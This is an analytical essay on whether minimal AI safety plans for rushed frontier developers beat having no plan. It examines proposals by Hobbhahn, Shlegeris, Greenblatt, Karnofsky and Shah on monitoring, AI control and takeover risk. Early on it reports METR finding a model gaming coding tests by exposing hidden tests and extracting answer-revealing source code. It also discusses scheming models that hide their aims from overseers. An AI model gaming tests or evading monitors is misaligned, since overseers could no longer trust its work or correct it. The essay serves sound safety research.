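# Is a realistic AI safety plan better than no plan?

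## Minimal safety plans and the argument for them

A minimal safety plan is a plan for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe that includes only measures a hurried developer with close competitors might accept. People who write such plans tend to call them inadequate but still defend them. They argue that companies will build very capable AI whether or not a good plan exists, so a modest plan that somebody uses does more for human survival than an excellent one that nobody uses. This argument combines several claims, and people can draw quite different conclusions from it.

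The companies in question are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI systems of their time. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, compete closely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it advertised the model's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A developer in that position has reason to think a month of extra safety work would give a rival a month's advantage.

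Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Mild cases already appear in ordinary testing. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the prompts can also affect the rate, so the rate doesn't cleanly measure the model's disposition to cheat.

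Minimal plans aim mainly to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A model that games a coding test is nowhere near doing this. The worry is about later systems that can deceive their overseers for a long time and are in charge of enough important work to benefit from it.

People disagree about how soon such systems might exist. "Short timelines" is the view that AI able to replace top AI researchers is at most a few years away. Anthropic has officially held something close to this view. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect systems on a par with Nobel prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined that forecast and doubted it. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts were sceptical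 of short timelines in 2025, then suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported on METR's investigation of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

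Short timelines rule out slow remedies. There is no time to develop a new science of how AI systems form their aims, and perhaps no time to negotiate a treaty. A plan can include only what a company could do with present tools in a couple of years.

### A plan for a developer who will not wait

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, tried to describe that remainder. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, but he published the post in his own name. He imagined a developer that fully believes it will build AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027 and offers to carry out whatever plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. He wanted the best possible plan to be ready for that company. He considered his own suggestions nowhere near sufficient and hoped that a funder would offer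 a prize for better ones.

The date came from a year-by-year forecast. Hobbhahn expected AI in 2025 to reliably complete machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours. In 2026 it would complete eight-hour tasks and occasionally produce research good enough for a leading conference. In 2027 an AI would replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of performance. In 2028 companies would have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers; in 2029 AI would be able to automate more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024; and in 2030 there would be billions of superhuman systems throughout society, including in the military.

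Nearly two years later, AI is ahead of this schedule on benchmarks and behind it on real work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish test tasks that take a person about a working week. It relies on press coverage of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Yet the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's own agents complete only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates are too low to be reliable, though both have at least doubled since March. The main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came mostly from people, which is relevant to the 2027 milestone. Ramez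 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the company data are the better guide and that the gap between them and the forecasts is growing.

Hobbhahn argued that even if his readers doubted the schedule, somebody should have a plan for it as long as they gave it more than a 10% chance. This seems right, for the same reason that a hotel needs a fire plan even if it will probably never burn.

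He named two things that a developer must achieve at a minimum, because he expected catastrophe by default without them. The first is to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone needs to run a copy. He wanted protection at level 4 or higher on the scale in a RAND report on securing model weights by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. The second is to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), say by a factor of ten, is not scheming successfully. Scheming here means that a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people who oversee it.

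Both goals are based on a particular scenario. One or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the United States and under government protection, build models that are roughly as capable as a top researcher and keep the best ones from the public. They use these models largely for safety research, and complete a hundred years' worth of human safety work in less than a year. Then they use the results to make the next, stronger system trustworthy and to keep its weights secure. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself to outside computers, nobody can guarantee that whoever runs the copy will use any of the safety work. And if the first automated researcher is scheming, its owners are relying on a scheming model to help make its successors safe.

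Hobbhahn called his assumptions conservative, and his assumptions about technology are. He counted only on improved versions of existing tools, not on a breakthrough in interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal states) or any other method. He expected no major treaty and no big new law in the US or the UK, which, as a commenter replied, leaves governments out of the plan. He also assumed, without arguing for it, that nobody is willing to stop racing. He adopted that assumption for the purposes of the post, while noting that developers with human-level AI could do things other than build a more powerful successor.

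He was less conservative about people. He assumed that the heads of the companies would be trustworthy enough to spend their first AGI on safety research. He also set aside war, sabotage of the training runs and bad international governance, hoping they would not get in the way. Such assumptions are hard to avoid in a short plan, but they mean that even minimal measures need fairly favourable conditions to work.

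Hobbhahn divided the measures into two layers and regarded the first as indispensable. It starts from the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that current models produce before they act. He argued that developers should keep this reasoning readable and faithful to what actually determines the model's behavior, even if ordinary applications then cost twice as much and high-stakes ones up to five times as much. He admitted that a company which refuses a fourth month of delay might refuse this too. Automated monitors would check the reasoning and the actions for signs of scheming or attempts to gain power. He also wanted control measures, which limit the damage a model can do even if it is scheming and its reasoning shows no sign of it. The first layer also includes research into how scheming arises, tests of whether the monitors and controls work, and physical and computer security.

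His second layer contains measures that reduce the risk substantially but that he would give up before those in the first. They include better versions of current alignment training, continued basic research, and more openness from companies about their reasoning on safety. They also include a kind of safety culture that he thought existed only in militaries, if anywhere, and was probably out of reach on this schedule.

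He left out the third, fourth and fifth layers that a great plan would have. He compared his plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before considering seatbelts, airbags or crumple zones.

One reader liked the measures but thought the tone too gloomy. This reader argued that if a developer kept the AI's reasoning readable and monitored it, the first AI to speed up alignment research would very likely not scheme successfully, even with no second line of defence, so Hobbhahn shouldn't write as though any omission leads to catastrophe. Hobbhahn agreed. He replied that he should have said that the risk without these measures clearly exceeds what humanity ought to take, and that this threshold is well below certainty. The correction matters when defending such a plan, because a set of measures can lower the risk a good deal and still leave it unacceptably high.

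### Shlegeris's talk and its preface

In his talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Buck Shlegeris (2023) of Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, told an effective altruism conference how he thought a company should align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. When he posted the transcript in June 2023, he added a preface in which he criticized the plan more harshly than most critics would have.

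The talk follows an imaginary company named Magma, which is close to building AI that would transform the economy. If Magma doesn't use its AI, there is a large risk that someone else's AI will cause a catastrophe, but if Magma uses its AI as fully as it can, that AI may carry out a coup. Shlegeris looked for a tolerable point between these dangers, over the one or two critical years in which AI goes from being not very important to running most things. Magma would have its AI do work that makes the situation safer, such as alignment research, hardening the world's computers against attack, or helping to enforce agreements about which models people may build. The hope is to finish enough of this work before the AI manages to turn on its owners.

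He began with the default approach, in which a company would probably train a model on whatever makes it capable cheaply, then on the tasks the company cares about, and reward outputs that look good. He saw two ways this could end in AI takeover. The evaluators may know less than the model about the consequences of its actions, in which case training rewards the model for manipulating them. Or they may judge every output correctly, but the model behaves well only until it has real power. He illustrated this second danger with the writer Holden Karnofsky's comparison to King Lear, who divided his kingdom between the daughters who flattered him.

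Magma would use AI systems to help check the outputs of the AI it is training, which addresses weak evaluation. To address the Lear problem, it would stage many fake opportunities for a coup and see whether the model takes one. Magma would also train the model to report suspicious behaviour by other copies of itself, check the model's most consequential decisions more carefully, and keep it away from things like nuclear launch codes. These measures take extra resources, and Shlegeris assumed that Magma had some slack. He also assumed that Magma was being as sensible as possible about alignment, which he named as one of the assumptions most likely to be mistaken.

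He acknowledged that the plan might not work. Magma might fail to build fakes that the model cannot tell from the real thing, since spotting a fake is in theory easier than making one. His overall probability of doom was about 25%, though it changed wildly from day to day, and he thought the plan did not seem clearly fine but might be okay. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from around the same time, described this family of methods as the AI companies' own best guess and probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, and referred readers to Shlegeris's talk.

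In the preface, Shlegeris regretted how relaxed he had sounded and wished he had begun the talk by saying that humanity deserves better than this plan. If companies followed a plan like his and deployed transformative AI within ten years, he wrote, the chance of AI takeover would be something like 10 to 20%. He found it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that risk on the world unilaterally. He thought that longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, should reject it, and so should anyone with ordinary moral views, because getting the enormous benefits of advanced AI a decade sooner does not justify the risk.

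Subtracting these figures from the 25% in the talk does not give the benefit of the plan. The 25% was his estimate for the world as a whole, including his uncertainty about what companies will do, while the 10 to 20% applies to the case in which they follow the plan and deploy. He gave no figure for companies that build without a plan.

Shlegeris explained why he had presented a plan with a 10 to 20% chance of takeover as if it were fairly good news. His estimate of the danger used to be much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates still were, so 10 to 20% had come to feel low. He noticed the error mostly through conversations with his collaborator Ryan Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards that a plan like this would probably not meet. He also blamed how he saw his job as an alignment researcher, which was to help developers make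 the best of whatever situation they were in. He regarded keeping them out of that situation as somebody else's job, so he often did not have in mind that the situation itself was unacceptable.

This division of labour is respectable, and most technical fields have something like it. Its weakness is that the person who knows the plan best has the least occasion to ask whether the emergency has to happen.

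Shlegeris did not withdraw the plan, though he had grown more hopeful that companies could be much more careful than was assumed in the talk. He found it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for enough coordination to reduce the risk to about 1%. He thought the main ways to do this were to slow down at the end, automating research over a decade rather than a year, and to have much better arguments that a system is safe before deploying it. But he still believed that something even riskier than his plan was likely to happen, so he thought it was worth some effort to get developers to do at least this well. He rejected working *only* on better plans. Putting nine tenths of the available effort into coordination and one tenth into Magma's emergency measures would be consistent with his view.

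### The argument in premises

Neither author set the argument out in steps, but their texts contain most of what it needs. A full version runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will be developed at about the same pace whatever the planner does. (This is the race premise.)
2. The developers who build it will accept only cheap measures, ones that cost them little delay, money or inconvenience.
3. Under those conditions, the plan makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be without the plan.
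4. Writing the plan does not make better outcomes much less likely. The most important of these is a coordinated slowdown, an agreement among developers or states, kept and checked, to develop AI more slowly.
5. Therefore, the plan saves lives in expectation.

The number of lives a plan saves "in expectation" is the number at stake multiplied by the reduction in the probability of losing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people from 20% to 19%. It saves 80 million lives in expectation, even though by far the most likely result is that it makes no difference. This is why people can defend a very modest plan with such large numbers, and why a plan that slightly raised the risk would lose so many lives in expectation.

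Hobbhahn and Shlegeris use the race premise differently. Hobbhahn supposes, for the sake of argument, that nobody will stop, and asks what follows. No one can object to supposing this, but it doesn't show that a plan will save actual people. Shlegeris forecast that something riskier than his plan was likely, which supports the argument to the extent that the forecast is true. If the race premise has a 70% probability, the plan provides its benefit in 70% of cases, and its effect in the other 30% is a separate question.

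The premise is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only the influence of the planner, typically one researcher or a small group. It could be true even if the heads of three companies could easily stop the race. "AI is inevitable" is a much stronger claim, which the argument does not need and neither author made.

Without the premise about undemanding measures, the plan may still save lives compared with no plan, but it loses the reason for choosing it over a better, more demanding one. That reason depends on political will, meaning how much delay, expense and inconvenience companies and governments will accept to lower the risk. Greenblatt's later Plans A to E also depend on political will. Hobbhahn fixed it at three months of delay by describing the kind of company his plan was for. Shlegeris was less specific and gave Magma "some" slack. Political will differs between companies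 and changes from year to year, so a fixed number makes planning easier but may go out of date quickly.

The argument rests mostly on the claim that the plan lowers the risk. For that to be true, the plan's measures have to work, as when monitoring catches some schemers, and some developer has to carry them out who would not have done so otherwise. Hobbhahn's story assumes this second condition, because the developer promises to do whatever he proposes. Shlegeris raised the opposite worry about his own material. He told his audience that the idea of using AI to help evaluate AI would have occurred to approximately everyone even if no alignment researcher had ever pointed it out. To the extent that this is true, the measure may be excellent, but the lives it saves may have been saved without the plan.

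Both authors left one premise unstated, the one about better outcomes. Shlegeris came nearest to stating it when he recommended both coordination and his plan, which makes sense only if work on the plan does not wreck the coordination. The premise needs the word "much", with a definite meaning. If publishing a plan makes a slowdown very slightly less likely, whether the conclusion still holds depends on how large the plan's benefit is and how much safer the slowdown would have been. The argument is therefore valid only if "much" means "by enough to cancel the gain".

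### What "better than no plan" can mean

Even with every premise granted, people can take the conclusion in four ways, and each asks for something different from the premises.

The most modest claim is that the plan is worth writing, and Hobbhahn's 10% threshold supports it. Writing the plan makes sense if there is a serious chance of short timelines and some prospect that the measures will work and that somebody will use them. An unpublished draft will not encourage anybody to race. The only real drawback is the time it takes, which matters when the writers could be working on something else. Shlegeris left it open in his talk whether technical research was the best thing he could be doing. Still, somebody who doubts half of the argument could accept that the plan is worth writing.

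Publishing a plan has effects of its own, because other people react to it. Hobbhahn wanted the AI companies to publish their detailed plans so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them, a benefit the premises do not mention. The risk is that readers may conclude that experts have the problem in hand, or that experts have given up on anything slower. The claim that a plan is worth publishing therefore depends heavily on the premise about better outcomes. It also depends on how the plan is presented, which is easy to underrate. Shlegeris's preface, for example, makes his plan much harder to quote as reassurance without changing any of its measures.

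The claim that a developer should follow the plan if it is going to build anyway depends only on the measures lowering the risk when that developer carries them out. It doesn't need the race premise, because it already assumes the decision to build. Nor does it depend on how the plan affects slowdowns, because it assumes they have already failed to stop this company. In Hobbhahn's car analogy, anyone set on driving should fit the brakes. Shlegeris accepted the claim only in a guarded form. He thought that following such a plan makes sense only in exceptionally dire circumstances, and that developers in those circumstances should nearly always put a lot of their effort into alternatives to deploying the dangerous model. Even if the plan is better than carelessness, a company still has to look for a better one and ask whether it has to build.

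The last and strongest claim is that having the plan is enough to justify building. The premises don't support this, because they only compare building with the plan to building without it. A justification for building has to compare it with not building, or with building later under better conditions. The phrase "better than nothing" obscures this difference because "nothing" can mean either no plan or no AI. The takeover risk of 10 to 20% that Shlegeris gives might well be lower than what a careless company would produce, but it is ten to twenty times the 1% he thought people might reach through coordination. He could therefore recommend the plan and call the risk unacceptable without contradicting himself.

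Magma's reason to deploy its AI in the talk, the danger of inaction, comes from the scenario, so Magma is not a counterexample. Shlegeris stipulated that other developers would pose a large risk if Magma held back, and a company facing such rivals would have some case for acting, with this plan or a better one. But showing that Magma's precautions are better than none doesn't establish how dangerous the rivals are, or whether another competitor makes them more or less careful. A real developer that wanted to justify itself this way would have to show that the world is safer with its project than without it. It could not rely on the race premise, which is about a planner with no influence on the pace of development, because a frontier developer influences at least its own pace.

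## Choosing what to compare the plan with

The case for a minimal safety plan depends on what would happen if nobody wrote one, which neither Hobbhahn nor Shlegeris described in any detail. "No plan" can mean at least four things, though it is easy to assume it means that companies take no precautions at all. The same plan can look very valuable or like a waste of time, depending on which of these it is compared with.

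The bleakest possibility is that, without the plan, developers do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They train each model on whatever makes it useful, then release it and hope it is safe. Compared with this, every precaution they take because of the plan counts in its favour.

Without a plan, employees might instead improvise. When they notice a model cheating or lying, they would do what any competent engineer would think of, such as having another model check its work. Compared with improvising, the plan adds only the measures that employees would have missed or put off.

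Many developers have also published their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they expect and how they intend to respond. If a developer would follow its framework anyway, an outside plan adds only what the framework lacks.

The last comparison is with what else the planners could do with their time. The months they spend on a minimal plan could go into a more demanding one or into a coordinated slowdown, so the minimal plan can make the world safer and still be a poor use of their time.

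Some invented figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose that a plan works exactly as its writers hoped, and that a developer following it runs a 20% risk of AI takeover. If the developer would otherwise have done nothing and run a 40% risk, the plan removes 20 percentage points. If it would have improvised and run a 23% risk, the plan removes three points. If it would have followed its own framework and run a 21% risk, the plan removes one point. Now suppose that the planners could have spent the same two years on diplomacy and raised the chance of a slowdown by ten percentage points, and that a slowdown would cut the risk from 21% to 1%. Diplomacy would then have removed two points in expectation, twice as much as the plan removes from the same 21%.

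### What developers and planners would do anyway

Doing nothing is a poor comparison for the largest developers. Rohin Shah leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, speaking for himself and not for Google, he pointed out that DeepMind had a team for this work well before he joined and that nothing forced the company to pay for one.

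Shah's team mostly knows what it should do, but has difficulty getting changes into Gemini, Google's flagship model. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as running fast, following instructions and handling many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advised outsiders to treat the company as apathetic, even though he thinks it does care, and to spell out exactly what they want done and why it won't harm anything else.

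If he is right, a list of sensible measures adds very little at Google DeepMind, but a measure that somebody has already tested against the other requirements could add a lot. His account also suggests that when a company can make only a few changes, a new one may replace another that was nearly as good. The plan's benefit is then only the difference between the two.

On Anthropic's alignment blog, staff have described a more organised kind of improvisation. They would audit a model during training, using many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for the rough cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looked intractable. They wouldn't need to understand misalignment in advance, but their audits would have to detect it.

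Published frameworks are harder to use as a baseline, because a company can change them. In the transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah gave the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version was full of commitments, and later versions replaced many of them with weaker wording. Shah approved of this, since the best measures change as research advances. For example, a few years ago many researchers wanted to put more alignment research into training data, and now they would rather filter it out, partly so that a misaligned model doesn't learn what safeguards to expect. Wiblin added a note that the policy's third version, which came out after the interview, mostly dropped the word "commitment".

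He thought Google's framework was a better guide to what Google would do, because Google had never promised much in it. He may be biased, since he works at Google, but for any company the baseline is what it will do when the time comes, and its published framework is only evidence about that.

Even a framework that a company follows faithfully may fail. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* rates the plan that Google published in April 2025 as the best from any frontier developer, but objects that it works only if eight conditions all hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be about 43%. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because conditions like these tend to hold or fail together, and because a company whose plan breaks down will presumably try something else. Some of the conditions can also be met in more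 than one way. For example, one holds if developers can align the AI that helps with later safety work, or if its misalignment would be easy to spot.

The same essay argues for plans that allow for several possible futures. Its main example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compare four scenarios and favour one they call "Off Switch and Halt". According to the essay, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. AI 2040: Plan A is a more recent and more ambitious proposal, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents as a wish list rather than a prediction.

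Work like this shows what a planner could do instead, but not that every planner should do it. Someone who is good at designing monitoring systems may have no talent for diplomacy. Shah's alternatives were more realistic. He said that if he changed careers, he would help AI governance speed up along with AI research, or score companies on their safety practices, as AI Lab Watch does. He believed that one person ran AI Lab Watch, perhaps half-time. For a technical researcher, the next best use of a year may be a project of that size rather than work on a treaty.

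### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) orders the scenarios by political will, from a world that takes the danger very seriously to one that makes little effort to address it. Several of the plans involve a handoff, the point at which people leave most further safety work to AI systems. The abstract of his post gives only some of the figures and no probabilities for the scenarios. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

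| Plan | Political will | Lead time for safety | What happens | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort | – |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps clumsy handoff | – |
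| D | Very little support within the company | – | A small team with limited computing power gets what research it can out of the AI and prepares a plausibly safe handoff | – |
| E | Almost none | – | Almost no dedicated effort | 75% |

Plan E is the right "no plan" baseline for a company that employs nobody to work on misalignment. For most of the companies that people write plans for, Plan D may be a better baseline, because its small team can exist without an outsider's document. If that team would have monitored the model anyway, the document contributes only what it helps the team do better.

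Hobbhahn's imaginary company is more willing than that. Its three months of delay put it towards the lower end of Plan C, if it has a lead to use up. Comparing its results with Plan E would attribute the effects of the company's good intentions to Hobbhahn's measures. The company had those intentions before it adopted the measures, and they would have led to some safety effort without him.

The same mistake is possible anywhere on the scale. The risk falls from 75% to 7% between Plan E and Plan A, but the two scenarios also differ in how governments behave and how many years researchers have, so the whole difference can't be credited to a document. A plan can raise political will, for instance by showing a nervous executive that some precautions are cheap. But describing what a willing company should do doesn't in itself make companies willing, so anyone who counts that effect has to argue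 for it separately.

Greenblatt weighed how likely and how risky each scenario was, and concluded that most effort should go to Plans C and D. He also stressed how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He seems to think effort helps most where a scenario is reasonably likely and extra work can still change the outcome. Plan A has the least risk left to remove, and it needs a degree of cooperation that nobody can count on. In Plan E, hardly anyone would act on technical advice, so he would concentrate there on raising political will.

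This suggests that people who write minimal plans have picked the right companies to write for, but it doesn't show that any particular plan improves on what those companies would do without it. Other people are also already writing plans for such companies. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap for a responsible company in a Plan C scenario, with notes on what to change if events turn out differently. Its writers call the roadmap a very rough draft, but a new plan for such a company still has to improve on it as well as on the company's own ideas.

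### How far improvisation might go

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky doubts that "plan" is the right word. He writes that people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and have to reach several goals to succeed, as when they start a company. He doesn't think AI risk is like that, so he prefers a playbook, a set of moves that each help a little if they go slightly well and a lot if they go very well, even when people neglect the others.

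Karnofsky's playbook has four parts: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. The standards part shows how he expected small efforts to pay off. He imagined a voluntary and rather vague standard, under which a company would not release a model that could copy itself and survive on its own unless it had strong evidence of security and alignment. Companies could find ways around it. But once several had signed up, the rest would look odd for refusing and might struggle to attract staff and customers, and governments might later write the standard into law. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is most relevant to his case for the careful company.

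The playbook rests on a claim about the baseline. *Success without dignity*, an earlier post by the same author, argued that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the field devoted to preventing it hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. The playbook repeats this claim but warns that such a chance is obviously not good enough. The claim is compatible with Greenblatt's much grimmer-looking table, since a 75% risk of takeover in Plan E leaves a 25% chance of avoiding it with almost no dedicated effort.

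Karnofsky's main reason for thinking that muddling through could succeed was that the first AI systems of roughly human ability might be fairly easy to align. If developers can reward a model accurately enough that it seldom gains by deceiving its supervisors, it may simply learn to do what they intend. These systems could then help with alignment research, security and enforcing standards. He also thought it plausible that alignment would prove extremely hard, and he did not predict that muddling through would succeed.

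Developers have not yet met his condition about accurate rewards. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, as one would expect of a model that had sometimes been rewarded for gaming its tests. This shows that developers have not solved a fairly basic problem by improvising, though it doesn't show that the model wants power.

Shah was more optimistic, for different reasons. He told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify his career, but that no argument had convinced him to expect it by default. Companies train models by trial and error on tasks lasting perhaps a week, so he expected models to learn to seek rewards within that time, not to form the long-range ambitions that would make taking over the world worthwhile. He also expected many problems to appear early enough for people to work on them. He put little weight on the good behaviour of current models, because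 they are not yet capable enough to raise the problems that worried him.

The argument about short tasks may become less convincing over time. Models already finish week-long test tasks, and companies have strong reasons to train them on longer ones. Shah acknowledged that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, but he didn't think this would happen by default.

Shlegeris similarly remarks that anybody would have thought of using AI to check AI. Together, these views make a respectable case that improvisation would work better than the phrase "no plan" suggests. That would be good for the world, but it would leave less for a plan to add.

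A plan is often worth less to someone who thinks improvisation is hopeless than to someone more optimistic about it. Somebody who thinks a company must clear five very difficult hurdles will not expect much from a plan that helps with one of them. A minimal plan is most likely to matter when the company would otherwise fail narrowly. Karnofsky had this kind of situation in mind when he wrote that small amounts of progress could make the crucial difference.

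### Whether Google DeepMind needs a plan for superintelligence

An outsider has little to add if developers already have a plan that reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Shah argued about this online with several critics in 2026, beginning with an objection to the claim that every company's plan is to have AI do its alignment homework. He said he thinks of AI help much as he thinks of hiring. New staff get more work done, and some may turn out to be bad at the job or disruptive, but nobody would describe his plan as hiring people and leaving them to do the work.

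One critic asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. He replied that it made no sense to have a plan in the sense people in AI safety use the word. If he had one, it was to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the defences in Google's April 2025 plan might work even for superintelligence, though he expected surprises. Those defences are better oversight and training to make the model aligned, plus monitoring and limits on access in case it isn't.

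He had told Wiblin much the same. He usually looks between three months and five years ahead. In the full transcript, he called it "sheer hubris" to claim even to have a plan for solving every problem that superintelligence might bring. If his team were unprepared for the next stage, its options would include slowing down, pausing, or going to governments.

The critic argued that large, important projects normally have a roadmap that people can check for gaps, and that if Google DeepMind had none for superintelligence, Shah should say so loudly, especially to its leaders. Shah answered that roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years, not very large ones, and that startups usually get similar advice. The critic then offered odds of at least ten to one that the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project and similar projects had early roadmaps, but admitted he hadn't checked.

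The history mostly supports him. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to a Moon landing within the decade, NASA had not decided how to get there, but its engineers knew the main options. They could send one enormous rocket straight to the Moon, assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or send a small lander down from a mother ship in lunar orbit. They chose the lander the following year.

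The Manhattan Project also started with a list of problems and possible answers. In 1941, a year before the US Army took over the work, a British committee had reported on how a uranium bomb might work, roughly how much uranium it would need and how a factory might separate the material. The Americans then pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once. Despite this roadmap, they ran into a serious unexpected problem in 1944, when physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the gun-type bomb they had designed for it. They had to reorganise the laboratory around implosion, which had been a minor project until then.

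Some of this supports Shah's side, since neither project foresaw all its problems. He also had a good reply to the bet. The critic had defined a roadmap as a set of core technical problems with plausible solutions to try, even if people later discarded them all. Shah said Google's April 2025 plan met that definition.

Google's plan, however, covers only part of the problem. NASA's options all went as far as landing on the Moon, and the British report went as far as building a bomb. Google's plan left the novel risks of superintelligence for later work, although Shah recalled that this phrase referred to risks other than misalignment. Two famous successes are also a small sample of large projects, and one biased towards success.

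A bigger difference is whether a project can recover when something goes wrong. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than twenty months while it redesigned the spacecraft. A developer that discovers its mistake because an AI has taken over will not have that time to fix it. Shah accepted that methods developed on systems that can't take over must at some point work on systems that can. But he argued that this step is much smaller than the gap between today's Gemini and superintelligence, so his team can prepare for it when it is closer.

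The main disagreement seems to be about how quickly AI capability will rise. If it rises gradually, people can study each generation before they build the next, and Shah's approach is reasonable. If AI speeds up its own development so much that new generations arrive within weeks, people may not have time to study them. Another participant in the exchange argued that either today's methods must work at every level of capability, or people must stay closely involved in developing new ones throughout. He doubted both. Shah expects the whole acceleration to take years, so continued human involvement seems more likely to him than to his critics.

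Much like Google DeepMind's plan, Hobbhahn's minimal plan concentrates on the first automated researcher and relies on its help with whatever follows. If the critics are right that Google DeepMind has no adequate plan for what comes later, Hobbhahn's plan doesn't fill that gap.

### Counting only the difference

Anyone defending a plan as better than nothing should first say who would carry it out. "The labs" is too broad an answer, because a measure that is routine at one company may be unheard of at another. It helps to also identify the people there who would do the work, whether a safety team of hundreds or three engineers.

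The next step is to write down what those people would do without the plan. The best evidence is what they do now, followed by what they have the staff and computing power to do. Their published framework is also evidence, but it is weaker if the company has a record of rewriting it. The planner can then estimate what the plan would change, subtract any measures it would displace, and compare what remains with the next best use of the months the plan would take.

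Shah said that Redwood Research's work on AI control had helped Google DeepMind more than any other outside research. Google had always intended to monitor its models, so Redwood can't take credit for monitoring. Leaving that out makes Redwood's contribution smaller but much easier to believe. Redwood added a way to measure how well different monitoring schemes work, and a distinction between models that developers trust and more capable ones that they don't. Shah said that this had influenced him a great deal.

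The benefit of Hobbhahn's first measure, keeping the AI's reasoning readable, shrinks in a similar way. Shah described monitoring that reasoning as something developers can already do, and his median guess was that it would remain useful for about four more years. At Google DeepMind, the plan's benefit would therefore be only any extra time that the reasoning stays readable because somebody persuaded the company to keep it that way. The whole benefit of monitoring could be credited to the plan at a company that had never considered it, provided someone there could be persuaded to read the plan.

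## Checking that the plan would work at a reckless developer

A minimal plan lowers the risk only if the developer it describes would carry it out. Planners usually describe that developer in a sentence or two before turning to the measures, so they can easily miss a mismatch between the two. A simple check is to list everything the plan requires, write beside each item what the plan assumes the developer will accept, and look for items the developer would refuse. This check doesn't require an opinion about how hard alignment is, so it's a good place to start.

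Hobbhahn began this check himself in *What's the short timeline plan?*, where he called his plan inconsistent in several ways. His only example was the higher cost of readable reasoning, but others are easy to find.

| What Hobbhahn wants | Main cost to the company | Would a company that refuses more than three months' delay accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, simple calculations on a model's internal states that detect bad behaviour | Almost no extra computing, but staff time to build and tune them | Yes |
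| A full team that builds and runs monitors | Salaries, and engineers who could do other work | Probably |
| Readable reasoning | Up to twice the running cost for ordinary uses and five times for high-stakes ones | Only if the real cost is near the bottom of the range |
| Early access to new models for the company's security staff | About three months before each public release | Only if other testing fills the same months |
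| Weight security at RAND's level 4 | Slower work, and perhaps years of preparation | Only if it has already begun |
| Agreement among its leaders on what evidence would make them pause | A pause of unknown length | Not if the pause could outlast three months |

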